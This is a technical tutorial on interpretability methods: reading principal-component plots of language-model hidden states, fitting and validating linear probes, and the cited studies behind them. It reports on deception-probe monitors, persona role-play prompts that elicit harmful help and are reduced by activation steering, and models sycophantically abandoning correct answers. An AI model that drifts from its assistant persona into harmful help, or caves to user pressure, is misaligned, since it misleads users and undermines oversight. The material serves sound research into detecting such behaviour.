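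The most demanding baseline for a monitor is another language model that reads the whole transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes work in which Parrack and colleagues measured how much such a monitor improved when it also received a deception probe's scores. This gain, which they call the "black-to-white boost", was weak overall. On the one dataset where the transcript was enough to settle whether a statement was true, the probe's scores made the monitor worse.

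## Reading a principal-component plot

Most papers on behavioural traits plot their examples before fitting anything. With thousands of coordinates and few examples, a probe can separate almost any two groups, even random ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels, so clusters that match them in a plot did not come from fitting the labels. But PCA ranks directions by variance, which is a poor guide to whether a trait can be read from the activations and a worse guide to whether the model uses it.

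### From hidden states to two axes

PCA begins by subtracting the average hidden state from every example, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix C. Its entry for two coordinates is the average product of their centred values, so the diagonal holds each coordinate's variance and the other entries record which coordinates rise and fall together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions v that satisfy

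Cv = λv

Each principal component is an eigenvector v of the activations' covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the examples' projections onto v. The first component has the largest λ, and each later one has the most variance of any direction perpendicular to those before it. Projections onto different components are uncorrelated (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). A component's share of the variance is its λ divided by the sum of all the λs.

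The four replies from the earlier toy example show how principal components differ from a mean difference. The sycophantic replies had the hidden states (3, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −1), and the candid ones had (0, −1, 4) and (−2, −3, 0). The first component is roughly (0.56, 0.52, 0.65) and explains 66% of the variance. Its largest entry is for the third coordinate, which varies the most but had no effect on the trait score. Along this component the sycophantic replies score 4.4 and −0.6 and the candid ones 0.5 and −4.2, so the groups overlap, although the mean difference separated them completely. The second component, which explains 33% of the variance, happens to separate them again.

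A scatter plot of two components omits the variation along all the others. With three coordinates, this is only 0.2% of the total variance, but with 3,584 it can easily be most of it. The plot's orientation is also arbitrary. If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and software picks one of them arbitrarily, so it doesn't matter whether sycophantic replies appear on the left or the right.

### A readable trait that the plot hides

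Suppose half of a set of replies are sycophantic and half are candid. Along one axis, the hidden states of the sycophantic replies average +2 and those of the candid replies average −2, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The total variance along this axis is 2² + 1² = 5. A probe that cuts at zero misclassifies only replies more than two standard deviations from their group's mean in the direction of the other group, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

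If we add two axes unrelated to sycophancy, such as the reply's length and how technical it is, each with a variance of 25, these become the first two components. The trait axis comes third, with 5/55 or 9% of the variance, and the scatter plot of the first two components shows a single cloud with the two colours thoroughly mixed.

The trait would have to be extremely easy for a probe to detect before it appeared in the plot. Moving the group means out to ±3 raises the probe's accuracy to 99.9%, but raises the variance along the trait axis only to 10. For that variance to exceed the variance along the other axes, the means would have to be at about ±4.9. A rare trait is even less likely to appear. If only one reply in 20 is sycophantic, the variance along the original trait axis drops from 5 to about 1.8, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

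In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to output two independent features of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly non-linear. The network learned both perfectly, and its output layer computed both from the same hidden layer by the same kind of linear classification. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top components showed clear clusters for the easy feature but no visible trace of the hard one.

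The hard feature was linearly readable and the network used it, so a single cloud in the plot is not evidence that a feature is unreadable or unused. Learning order caused part of the gap between the easy and hard features, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which describes the original experiments, singles out PCA as a method that explicitly favours high-variance features. Flattery is probably more like the hard feature than the easy one, because recognising it requires comparing the reply's claims with the facts.

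The same reasoning applies to claims about where in a model a trait appears. In the personality-editing study *DPN-LE*, clusters first appeared at the layers where the trait became one of the largest sources of variance. A probe might well have detected the trait in earlier layers.

### Clusters that come from something else

A plot can also mislead in the opposite way, by showing clear clusters that reflect something other than the trait. Suppose that 90% of the sycophantic replies are about users' poems, 90% of the candid ones are about code, and the hidden states don't encode sycophancy. Along the topic axis, poems average +5 and code −5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first component then separates the replies by topic, and the plot shows two tight, well-separated clusters, one 90% sycophantic and the other 90% candid. A probe that uses only the topic would classify replies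 as sycophantic or candid with 90% accuracy.

The stray points in this plot show that the clusters reflect topic rather than the trait. If the clusters came from the trait, the misplaced colours should lie mostly near the boundary. Instead, they sit in the middle of the wrong cluster, and colouring the same points by topic removes them. If all the sycophantic replies were about poems, however, there would be no strays and the two colourings would be identical, so the plot could not show whether the clusters came from trait or topic. The three neat clusters in the study of reasoning types had this problem, because each type came from its own benchmark.

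Aiersilan (2026) found in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* that choosing a layer by how well its clusters separate can make the problem worse. The study gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters true and false answers from four datasets, 400 items from each, and read the hidden state at each answer's last token. The answers came from the datasets, so "hallucination" here means a false statement the model reads, not one it generates. The best linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, and on the three natural-language datasets they did best in the middle or later layers.

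For one set of plots, Aiersilan did not use a probe to choose the layer, but picked the one with the highest "separation ratio", which is the distance between the two group means divided by the average spread within a group. In 6 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, this was block 0, before the first transformer layer. No information has passed between tokens by then, so the hidden state at the last token depends only on which token it is. The plots at block 0 showed heavily overlapping clouds, and Aiersilan attributes the high ratios to word identity. Mistral-7B on the HaluEval dataset was one of the six, even though a probe at block 18 separated its true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.998.

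The ratio has the same weakness as the plot, because irrelevant variance adds to the spread. In the example with two unrelated axes, the group means are 4 apart and a typical reply is √(1 + 25 + 25) ≈ 7.1 from its group's mean, so the ratio is 0.56. If another layer had means only 2 apart and a within-group variance of 1 on all three axes, its ratio would be 2/√3 ≈ 1.15, twice as high, but a probe's accuracy would be only 84%.

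In the main text, Aiersilan nevertheless presents the ratio as independent support for the probes, saying it rises through the early layers and levels off at the layers where the probes perform best. This seems inconsistent with the appendix, where Mistral's ratio on TruthfulQA, one of the datasets described this way, is highest at block 0. PCA plots of Llama and Qwen at their best probing layers on TruthfulQA do show clear separation, but those layers had already been chosen using the labels.

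### The Assistant Axis

The best-known principal-component plot of a language model's character comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied how the Assistant, the helpful character that chat models adopt by default, relates to other characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play.

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles with the help of another language model, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and the models under study answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues then averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all the tokens of the replies in a category. A role could have one average for full role-play and another for partial role-play, so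 they ran PCA on between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.

The role space was fairly low-dimensional. Four components explained 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, but it took 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at one end of the first component, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the other. Lu and colleagues compared the models by correlating the roles' positions along each component. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was still 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but no higher than 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to the other two models'.

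They interpreted the first component as similarity to the Assistant, and had better evidence for this than the role names. They projected the model's default replies, which were not used in the PCA, onto each of the top ten components. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default was within 0.03 of one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of the other nine.

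#### Averages, not replies

Each point in these plots is the average of up to 1,200 replies, and averaging can turn a single cloud into tight clusters. In the sycophancy example, if each point is the average of 1,200 replies of one kind and the replies vary independently, the standard deviation along each unrelated axis shrinks from 5 to 0.14, while the two group means stay 4 apart. The trait's share of the variance rises from 9% to 99%. Both plots use the same hidden states, but the trait is visible only after averaging.

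This is a sensible way to compare roles, especially because every role answers the same questions, so differences in subject matter largely cancel. But it doesn't show how well a role can be identified from a single reply. Lu and colleagues found that the role components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance across 18,777 replies to ordinary chat prompts. They suggest that the rest reflects the replies' content and syntax. The models were presumably in the Assistant role for nearly all of these replies, which would lower the figure. Even so, a plot used to monitor single replies is likely to be far messier than the published one.

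#### From the component to a contrast

For their later experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced the first component with the average default hidden state minus the average of the full role-play vectors. They call this difference the Assistant Axis. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. These values are high for vectors with thousands of coordinates, but at a cosine of 0.71, about half of the axis's squared length is perpendicular to the first component.

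The leading principal component and the mean difference are easy to confuse. Anthropic's summary of *The Assistant Axis* uses the name "Assistant Axis" for the leading component in its text and for the mean difference in a caption. The abstract of the paper's conference version drops the reference to the leading component.

Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast to anyone repeating their work, because the first component of another model may not be the axis they want. In Llama 3.1 70B, unlike Llama 3.3 70B, the first component did not clearly distinguish Assistant-like roles, and the default replies were not at either end of it. The contrast always compares the Assistant with the other roles, because the researcher chooses the two groups, but its quality depends on that choice.

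The study then tested the contrast by steering. The models received one of 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, they typically said that they were language models. When steered away from the Assistant, all three took on other identities more often, and Qwen, in the role of an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, poetic prose. A second test used 1,100 prompts that asked for harmful help and assigned the model a character willing to give it. The prompts worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, and steering towards the Assistant lowered that rate significantly.

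Steering all the time risks damaging a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues also tried a lighter intervention called activation capping. If the projection of a hidden state h onto the axis v falls below a threshold τ, they raise it to τ, and otherwise leave it alone:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role data and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%), with no loss on four tests of ability.

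These experiments are good evidence that the contrast is controllable. The plot could not have provided that evidence, but it did suggest which direction to test. Steering along the first component had similar effects, although capping it prevented fewer harmful replies in both models.

### The first component depends on the list

Lu and colleagues measured the main axis of variation among their 275 roles, though they describe this Assistant Axis as the main axis of variation in persona space. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, put the same 240 questions to models playing 75 roles. They chose 15 roles at each of five social scales, from individuals, such as a worried parent, to nations and global bodies, such as the president of the World Bank.

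One of their models was Qwen3-32B, which Lu and colleagues had also used. At its middle layer, the first component now explained 46% of the variance and ran from small-scale roles to large-scale ones. Its cosine similarity with the difference between the large-scale and small-scale averages was 0.98. The default Assistant, which had been at the edge of the first component, was now closest to the middle of the five levels.

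Qin and colleagues conclude that social scale is the dominant direction of role space. Their controls support the existence of such a direction. For example, the ordering held in two 8-billion-parameter models when every role was followed by identical text. But scale dominates largely because the 75 roles were chosen to differ in scale. A list of roles that differed mainly in politeness would probably have produced a politeness axis.

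The language of the examples also affects the direction, even when it is computed as a mean difference. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed the Assistant contrast in Qwen3-32B for 30 languages besides English. The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low Swahili figure, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other.

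### When each point is a trait

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* applies PCA to the 385 trait directions mentioned earlier, so each point in the plot is a whole trait rather than a single reply. For each trait, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote replies in the style of characters from the two ends of a scale, such as warm and cold. The paper averaged the layer-20 hidden states for each end and subtracted one average from the other to get the trait's direction.

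The first component explained 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. Traits related to knowledge and precision loaded on the first, and traits related to warmth on the second. In 1968, psychologists found much the same two dimensions in human impressions of personality. The study also compared the model with 77 million ratings of fictional characters by volunteers. The similarities between pairs of traits in the model correlated at 0.77 with those in the human ratings, and at 0.71 without the pairs that people treat as near-synonyms.

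This is strong evidence that the model's trait directions are arranged much as people arrange traits. It doesn't show that any of these traits is separable, because the plot contains no replies and so can't show how much they overlap. Warmth could dominate the plot even if the replies from warm and cold characters overlapped heavily. In a separate test that does bear on separability, the researchers projected the quoted lines of 256 characters not used to build the directions and compared the resulting profiles with human ratings. The median correlation across all traits was 0.33, which is well above chance but far too low to read one character reliably. The researchers note that they studied only one model and did not test whether it uses this geometry.

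Which end of a trait's scale counts as positive is arbitrary, and the study states that swapping the ends leaves the geometry unchanged. This is exactly true only if the PCA skips centring, because reversing one trait's vector changes the average that centring subtracts. With 385 traits pointing in mixed directions, that average is probably small, so the effect should be small too, but it might not be with only ten traits.

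### What to report beside a plot

A reader needs to know how much of the variance each plotted component explains and how many components it takes to reach some fixed share, such as 70%. These figures are easy to get wrong. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found 26.7% and 13.4% for the first two components of 171 emotion vectors, and reports that the original study gave 26% and 15% in one caption but 27% and 14% on its axis labels. One unit should also have the same length on both axes, as *Ten quick tips for effective dimensionality reduction* recommends. Plotting software often stretches both components to fill a square, which makes a minor component look as important as the major one.

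The caption should state whether each point is a token, a reply, or an average over replies, and how many replies each average covers. If the points are averages but the claim is about single replies, the paper should plot the single replies too.

A principal-component plot should come with an explanation of how the researcher chose the layer and the components. The component that separates the groups can change with depth. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) studied a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. It found that moments of mostly listening and mostly talking separated along the first component in shallow layers and along the second in deeper ones. The paper tentatively suggests that the first component in the deeper layers reflected the content of the speech instead. It is therefore reasonable to look beyond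 the first component, but picking the one with the largest effect size out of dozens will exaggerate the gap between the groups unless the researcher measures it again on held-out data. The simplest safeguard is to fix the layer in advance or show the plot for every layer.

Finally, researchers should show the same plot with the points coloured by each likely confound. Biologists do this routinely, because cells that went through different machines can form separate clusters. An example plot from *Scater*, a software package for single-cell data, uses colour for the patient and shape for the machine, and *A Galaxy-based training resource for single-cell RNA-sequencing quality control and analyses* adds the technician and the day of processing to the list of things to check. For sycophancy, the equivalents would be the source dataset, the topic, the length of the reply, its first word, the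 wording of the system prompt and whether the user's claim was true. If one of these fits the clusters better than the trait does, the clusters probably don't reflect the trait. If one fits equally well, the researcher needs new examples to tell the two apart.

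## Fitting and validating a probe

Unlike PCA, mean differences and linear probes use the labels, so they can detect a trait too faint to appear in a plot, but they can also appear to detect one that isn't there. Fitting a probe therefore involves choosing an estimator, the rule that turns labelled examples into a direction, and then showing that the probe's score isn't due to chance in the sample.

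### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is the mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states with and without the trait. It ignores how much the hidden states vary within each group.

The Fisher discriminant corrects for that variation. Let Σ be the within-group covariance matrix, computed as for PCA except that each example has its own group's average subtracted. The discriminant is

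w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

This direction has the largest gap between the group means relative to the spread within the groups. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the projection onto it.

Logistic regression, the most common probe, doesn't estimate a covariance. It models the probability that a hidden state h has the trait as

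p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and picks the w and b that minimise

average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + α‖w‖²

The last term is the regularisation penalty, which discourages large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form and tunes α on a separate development set.

The three estimators are closely related. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the log-odds of the trait are a linear function of h with slope Σ⁻¹Δμ, so logistic regression with unlimited data and no penalty finds the Fisher direction. A very large α keeps w so close to zero that its direction approaches that of the mean difference. If a plane separates the training examples perfectly and α is close to zero, logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap between the two groups' nearest examples.

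Many researchers rescale every coordinate to unit variance before fitting a logistic regression. The fitted weights apply to the rescaled coordinates, and dividing each weight by its coordinate's original standard deviation gives the direction in the original activation space. Without this division, the cosine between a logistic direction and a mean difference is meaningless.

### Using a coordinate that doesn't differ

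Suppose sycophantic replies score on average one unit higher than candid ones on a first coordinate and the same on a second, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The first coordinate might respond to both flattery and general warmth, and the second only to warmth.

The inverse of Σ has rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), each divided by 0.19, so the discriminant points along (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees from the mean difference. Projecting onto the mean difference puts the groups 1 apart with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. The score x₁ − 0.9x₂ has the same gap, but subtracting 0.9x₂ removes most of the warmth from x₁. This reduces the variance to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 and raises the AUROC to 0.95.

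The two groups have the same average on the second coordinate, so the weight of −0.9 does not mean that sycophantic replies score low there. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix gives (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along Δμ, the actual difference between the groups' averages. Sadeghi and Becker use the general version of this result, which comes from brain imaging, to explain why the best direction for reading a trait may not be the best one for steering.

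The gain also depends on the correlation between warmth and the first coordinate. If the two were unrelated in a new set of conversations, the discriminant's AUROC would fall to 0.70, below the 0.76 of the plain mean difference. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built probes for true and false statements. They sensibly applied the inverse covariance only when testing on statements from the dataset used to fit the probe, and used the plain mean difference on all other datasets.

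The example also shows that a popular test, removing the mean difference between two groups and probing again, is weaker evidence than it seems. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) probed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the difference between factual and hallucinated text in three datasets. Removing the mean difference from the hidden states lowered the average AUROC to 0.499, and they concluded that a single mean shift dominates the signal. But removing it gives the two groups equal averages, so a linear probe performs at chance, as in the study of reasoning types. Doing the same in the two-coordinate example would also lower the AUROC to 0.5, even though the second coordinate raised it from 0.76 to 0.95.

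### How much to trust the covariance

Researchers have to estimate Σ, which has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries for hidden states with d coordinates. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports 2.4 to 4.7 million such entries for the models it tested, and notes that inverting the matrix carries errors in the estimate into the probe's direction. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

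The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ applies nearly the full correction for covariance, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.45), which is 24 degrees from the mean difference and has an AUROC of 0.87. Regularisation makes the probe worse in this example because Σ is assumed to be known exactly. With real hidden states, Σ has to be estimated, so part of the correction is noise and some regularisation helps.

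Sadeghi and Becker varied λ for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all six combinations, the probe worked best when λ was close to the average within-group variance per coordinate, where the AUROC on held-out data was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. The hallucination study found a similar ordering, with averages of 0.834 for the mean difference, 0.920 for a regularised discriminant, 0.928 for logistic regression without a penalty and 0.952 with one. On chat versions of the models, making the penalty a thousand times stronger than a common default raised the AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957.

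For some behavioural traits, logistic regression and the mean difference give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the two directions for compassion had average cosines of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty the averages were 0.94 and 0.80, with the lower one in the model where the two groups overlapped more. Sadeghi and Becker's directions near the best probe had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The estimator and its penalty can change both the direction and the score, so a paper that reports "the honesty direction" without naming them is incomplete.

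### Why a probe can separate arbitrary labels

Suppose 300 replies, each represented by a hidden state h with 4,096 coordinates, are labelled +1 or −1 by coin toss. A probe fits these labels perfectly if its weights w make w · h equal the label of every reply. This gives 300 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution as long as no hidden state is an exact linear combination of the others. The probe is then 100% accurate on the replies used to fit it, but no better than chance on new ones.

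A discriminant with almost no regularisation separates the groups even more sharply. Once each group's average is subtracted, the 300 replies vary along at most 298 directions. The difference between the group means almost always has a component outside those directions, and every reply in a group has exactly the same projection onto that component. The two groups therefore look perfectly distinct, even though their labels were assigned by coin flip.

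The mean difference is less flexible, because it doesn't search for a plane that separates the examples. But each example contributes to its own group's average (a twenty-sixth of it in a group of 26), which shifts the direction slightly towards that example. Scoring the same examples along that direction therefore inflates both the AUROC and the effect size.

Researchers should score a probe only on examples they did not use to fit it. When examples are scarce, they use cross-validation: they divide the data into parts, fit the probe on all but one, score the remaining part, and repeat until they have scored every part. Near-duplicates must stay in the same part, including conversations that share a question, matched pairs, and prompts written from one template. Rescaling and the choice of layer and penalty should also use only the fitting data.

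### The capitulation direction

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) shows how much difference this makes. The paper studies a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, received a scripted objection, and answered again. The objection was plain doubt ("Are you sure?"), a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a claim that everyone else disagreed. Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of these exchanges and Llama in 43.1%. When the initial answer was wrong, similar pressure led Qwen to a correct one only 12.5% of the time and Llama only 14.0%.

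#### Getting the labels right

A program that checks whether a reply contains the correct trivia answer can't reliably detect capitulation, because a model that gives in often mentions the answer it is giving up. "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars", so the program would mark it correct. Aamir and Bin Adil instead used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge which answer each reply finally settled on. This raised the measured rate of capitulation by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. With the program's labels, the direction would have been computed by comparing capitulations with a group that included many mislabelled capitulations.

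In their first version of the judging, the code that read the verdicts searched for "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it recorded every wrong answer as right. They noticed the bug because a 1.5-billion-parameter model appeared to answer every trivia question correctly. They later checked a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, but had no full set of human labels to compare them with.

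#### Finding the direction and testing it

They read the hidden state at the last prompt token, just before the second answer, at every layer. For each question on which a model had given in to some objections and resisted others, they took the difference between the average hidden states for the two outcomes, then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing exchanges about the same question prevents the resulting direction from simply reflecting how hard the topic is.

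In a pilot with Qwen, a direction computed from 52 exchanges about 13 questions had an AUROC of 0.81 on those same exchanges. The AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which was itself suspicious. Holding out whole questions reduced it to 0.53. When they recomputed the direction from 355 exchanges, its AUROC on those same exchanges was only 0.62 at the selected layer, compared with 0.79 in the pilot, as one would expect if the higher score was an artefact of having too few examples.

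For the full experiment, they decided in advance that the AUROC on held-out questions had to reach 0.70 and exceed a threshold based on shuffled labels. To get this threshold, they shuffled the labels within each question 20 times, repeated the whole procedure each time, and took the mean AUROC plus two standard deviations. As a positive control, they also tested for a difference they knew the hidden states contained, which was whether the prompt included an objection at all.

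| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same exchanges as used for the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled-label threshold | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model came near an AUROC of 0.70. Qwen narrowly passed the shuffled-label threshold, but that is very weak evidence of a capitulation direction. Exchanges about the same question still differ in the type of objection, and Qwen gave in to plain doubt 49.7% of the time but to the expert and the emotional user only 37.7% of the time. By the study's counts, a score based only on the type of objection would have an AUROC of about 0.56 in either model.

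#### What the null result leaves open

Aamir and Bin Adil caution that their result doesn't rule out an internal representation of sycophancy. They tested only two very small models at one token position. A representation might still be found in larger models or in individual attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), or by using non-linear probes or combinations of several directions. They also planned to run ablation only if the bar was passed. It wasn't, so the study has no direct evidence about control over behaviour.

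They tried only mean differences, which is a further reason for caution about their conclusion that no single linear direction of usable strength is readable in this setting. In at least one of Sadeghi and Becker's six cases, the mean difference had an AUROC of about 0.60 on held-out data, while a regularised discriminant reached at least 0.96. A penalised logistic regression might likewise have found a usable direction in Qwen or Llama, although with only 48 and 40 matched questions it might also have found nothing.

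The positive control doesn't settle this either. A prompt with an objection is longer and has an extra turn, and the direction for it appeared in the first layers, so almost any method would have found it. Finding it shows that the code worked, but a subtle trait needs a more sensitive test. *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for signs that a model represents continuations it doesn't go on to choose. The score on one of its positive controls rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the number of training examples grew from about 218 to 421 and 852. A researcher who stopped at 218 examples could easily have missed information that the hidden states contained. The best positive control is therefore a property about as subtle as the trait, tested with the same number of examples.

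### What shuffled labels can rule out

A shuffled-label test measures how accurate a probing procedure is when the training labels are unrelated to the hidden states. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels, leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged, and refits the probe. With enough examples and proper cross-validation, accuracy should be close to chance. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that process images, assigned random labels to 1,000 hidden states in each of three models. Cross-validated accuracy did not exceed 53% at any layer of any model, whereas probes for real differences in the input peaked at 99% or more.

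The shuffled-label run has to repeat every choice made in the real run, and the choice of layer is the one most often left out. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the labels for probes that predict whether a model's medical answer is correct. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but at the best layer it averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case. Real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so picking the best layer doesn't explain that result. A real score of 0.60 at the best layer would have seemed good compared with 0.488, even though shuffled labels had produced a higher score at the best layer.

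This probably affects the capitulation study too. Its shuffled runs averaged 0.504 for Qwen and 0.487 for Llama, which suggests that the best layer was not selected separately for each run from the 28 or 16 available. If so, the thresholds were too low, and Qwen's narrow pass is even weaker evidence. The problem shrinks with more data. In the hallucination study, which had at least 4,135 examples per dataset, choosing the layer inside the cross-validation lowered the AUROC by at most 0.010.

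Shuffling the labels does not rule out confounds. In the apology example, it breaks the labels' link with the users' anger as well as with apology, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the test appears to confirm the direction. In the medical study, the shuffled-label result supports the conclusion that something in the hidden states is associated with correctness. It does not support the study's stronger conclusion that the probe detects correctness rather than spurious structure.

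### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing probes on meaningless labels goes back largely to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. These probes were about 97% accurate, but it was unclear how much of that accuracy came from ELMo and how much from what the probes had learned themselves.

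For their control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed on new sentences, but only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made memorising the random tags much easier.

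Only some kinds of regularisation helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular method, did little to improve the neural networks' selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. These results are one reason why linear probes became the default, although a linear probe can also memorise a great deal, as its 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows.

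In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a flaw in the reasoning behind control tasks. If control accuracy reflected only the probe's ability to learn the task, it wouldn't depend on which model the hidden states came from. They ran the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Accuracy was lower on the random copy, falling from 48.8% to 35.8% for a logistic regression and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural network. Control accuracy therefore also reflects how easily a probe can recognise individual words in the hidden states. A layer can have low selectivity simply because it preserves word identity well, which is no reason to doubt that it also encodes parts of speech.

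Control tasks in their original form are of limited use for behavioural traits. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A probe can memorise a word's random label and be correct when the word recurs in new text, but a whole reply hardly ever recurs. Assigning random labels to whole replies therefore amounts to the shuffled-label test, where the expected score on new examples is 0.5.

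### Random features and reverse prediction

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can be accurate on perfect held-out data even when the network has learned nothing. A network with random weights computes many non-linear functions of its input, and with enough of them, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth function of the input. They prove that a finite number of these random features is enough to reach a given error, and that the number sufficient in their proof grows with the complexity of the function.

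They contrast this with what they call a linear world model. Let z be the quantities that generated the input, such as the positions of objects in a picture, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and none are correlated. A network f is a linear world model of z if

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x)

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with z and its variance is at most σ² times the variance that z accounts for. When σ² is small, the chosen quantities explain most of what varies in the hidden states. This is much stronger than the claim that a probe can read them.

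To tell the two cases apart, they run the prediction backwards. An ordinary probe predicts z from the hidden state. Their reverse measure uses the best linear prediction of the hidden state from z, and reports the share of its variance explained:

R²(reverse) = (variance explained by z) / (variance explained by z + variance of ε)

This share has a ceiling. If z contains r independent quantities, it can't exceed the share of variance in the first r principal components.

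In their simulation, z was a point in a square. They passed its two coordinates through 256 random cosine waves and then through a small neural network. A linear probe could recover the point almost perfectly from an untrained network once it was about 100 units wide. At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to report the point, and 0.99 for one also trained with a penalty on large weights, although ordinary probes were essentially perfect on all three.

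The simulation establishes that probe accuracy alone doesn't show how a network organises its hidden states, but it is less clear that random features explain why probes succeed on real networks. The pretrained networks that Kutluozen and colleagues tested were all vision models. In one of them, DINOv3-B/16, probes for object positions had an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for an untrained copy, or 0.66 with a better-tuned penalty. In the reverse direction, R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained copy. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the gap is also large in language models: logistic regression identified parts of speech with 89.6% accuracy in GPT-2 and 38.8% in a copy with random weights. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the model takes little compute and helps show how much random features contribute for a given trait.

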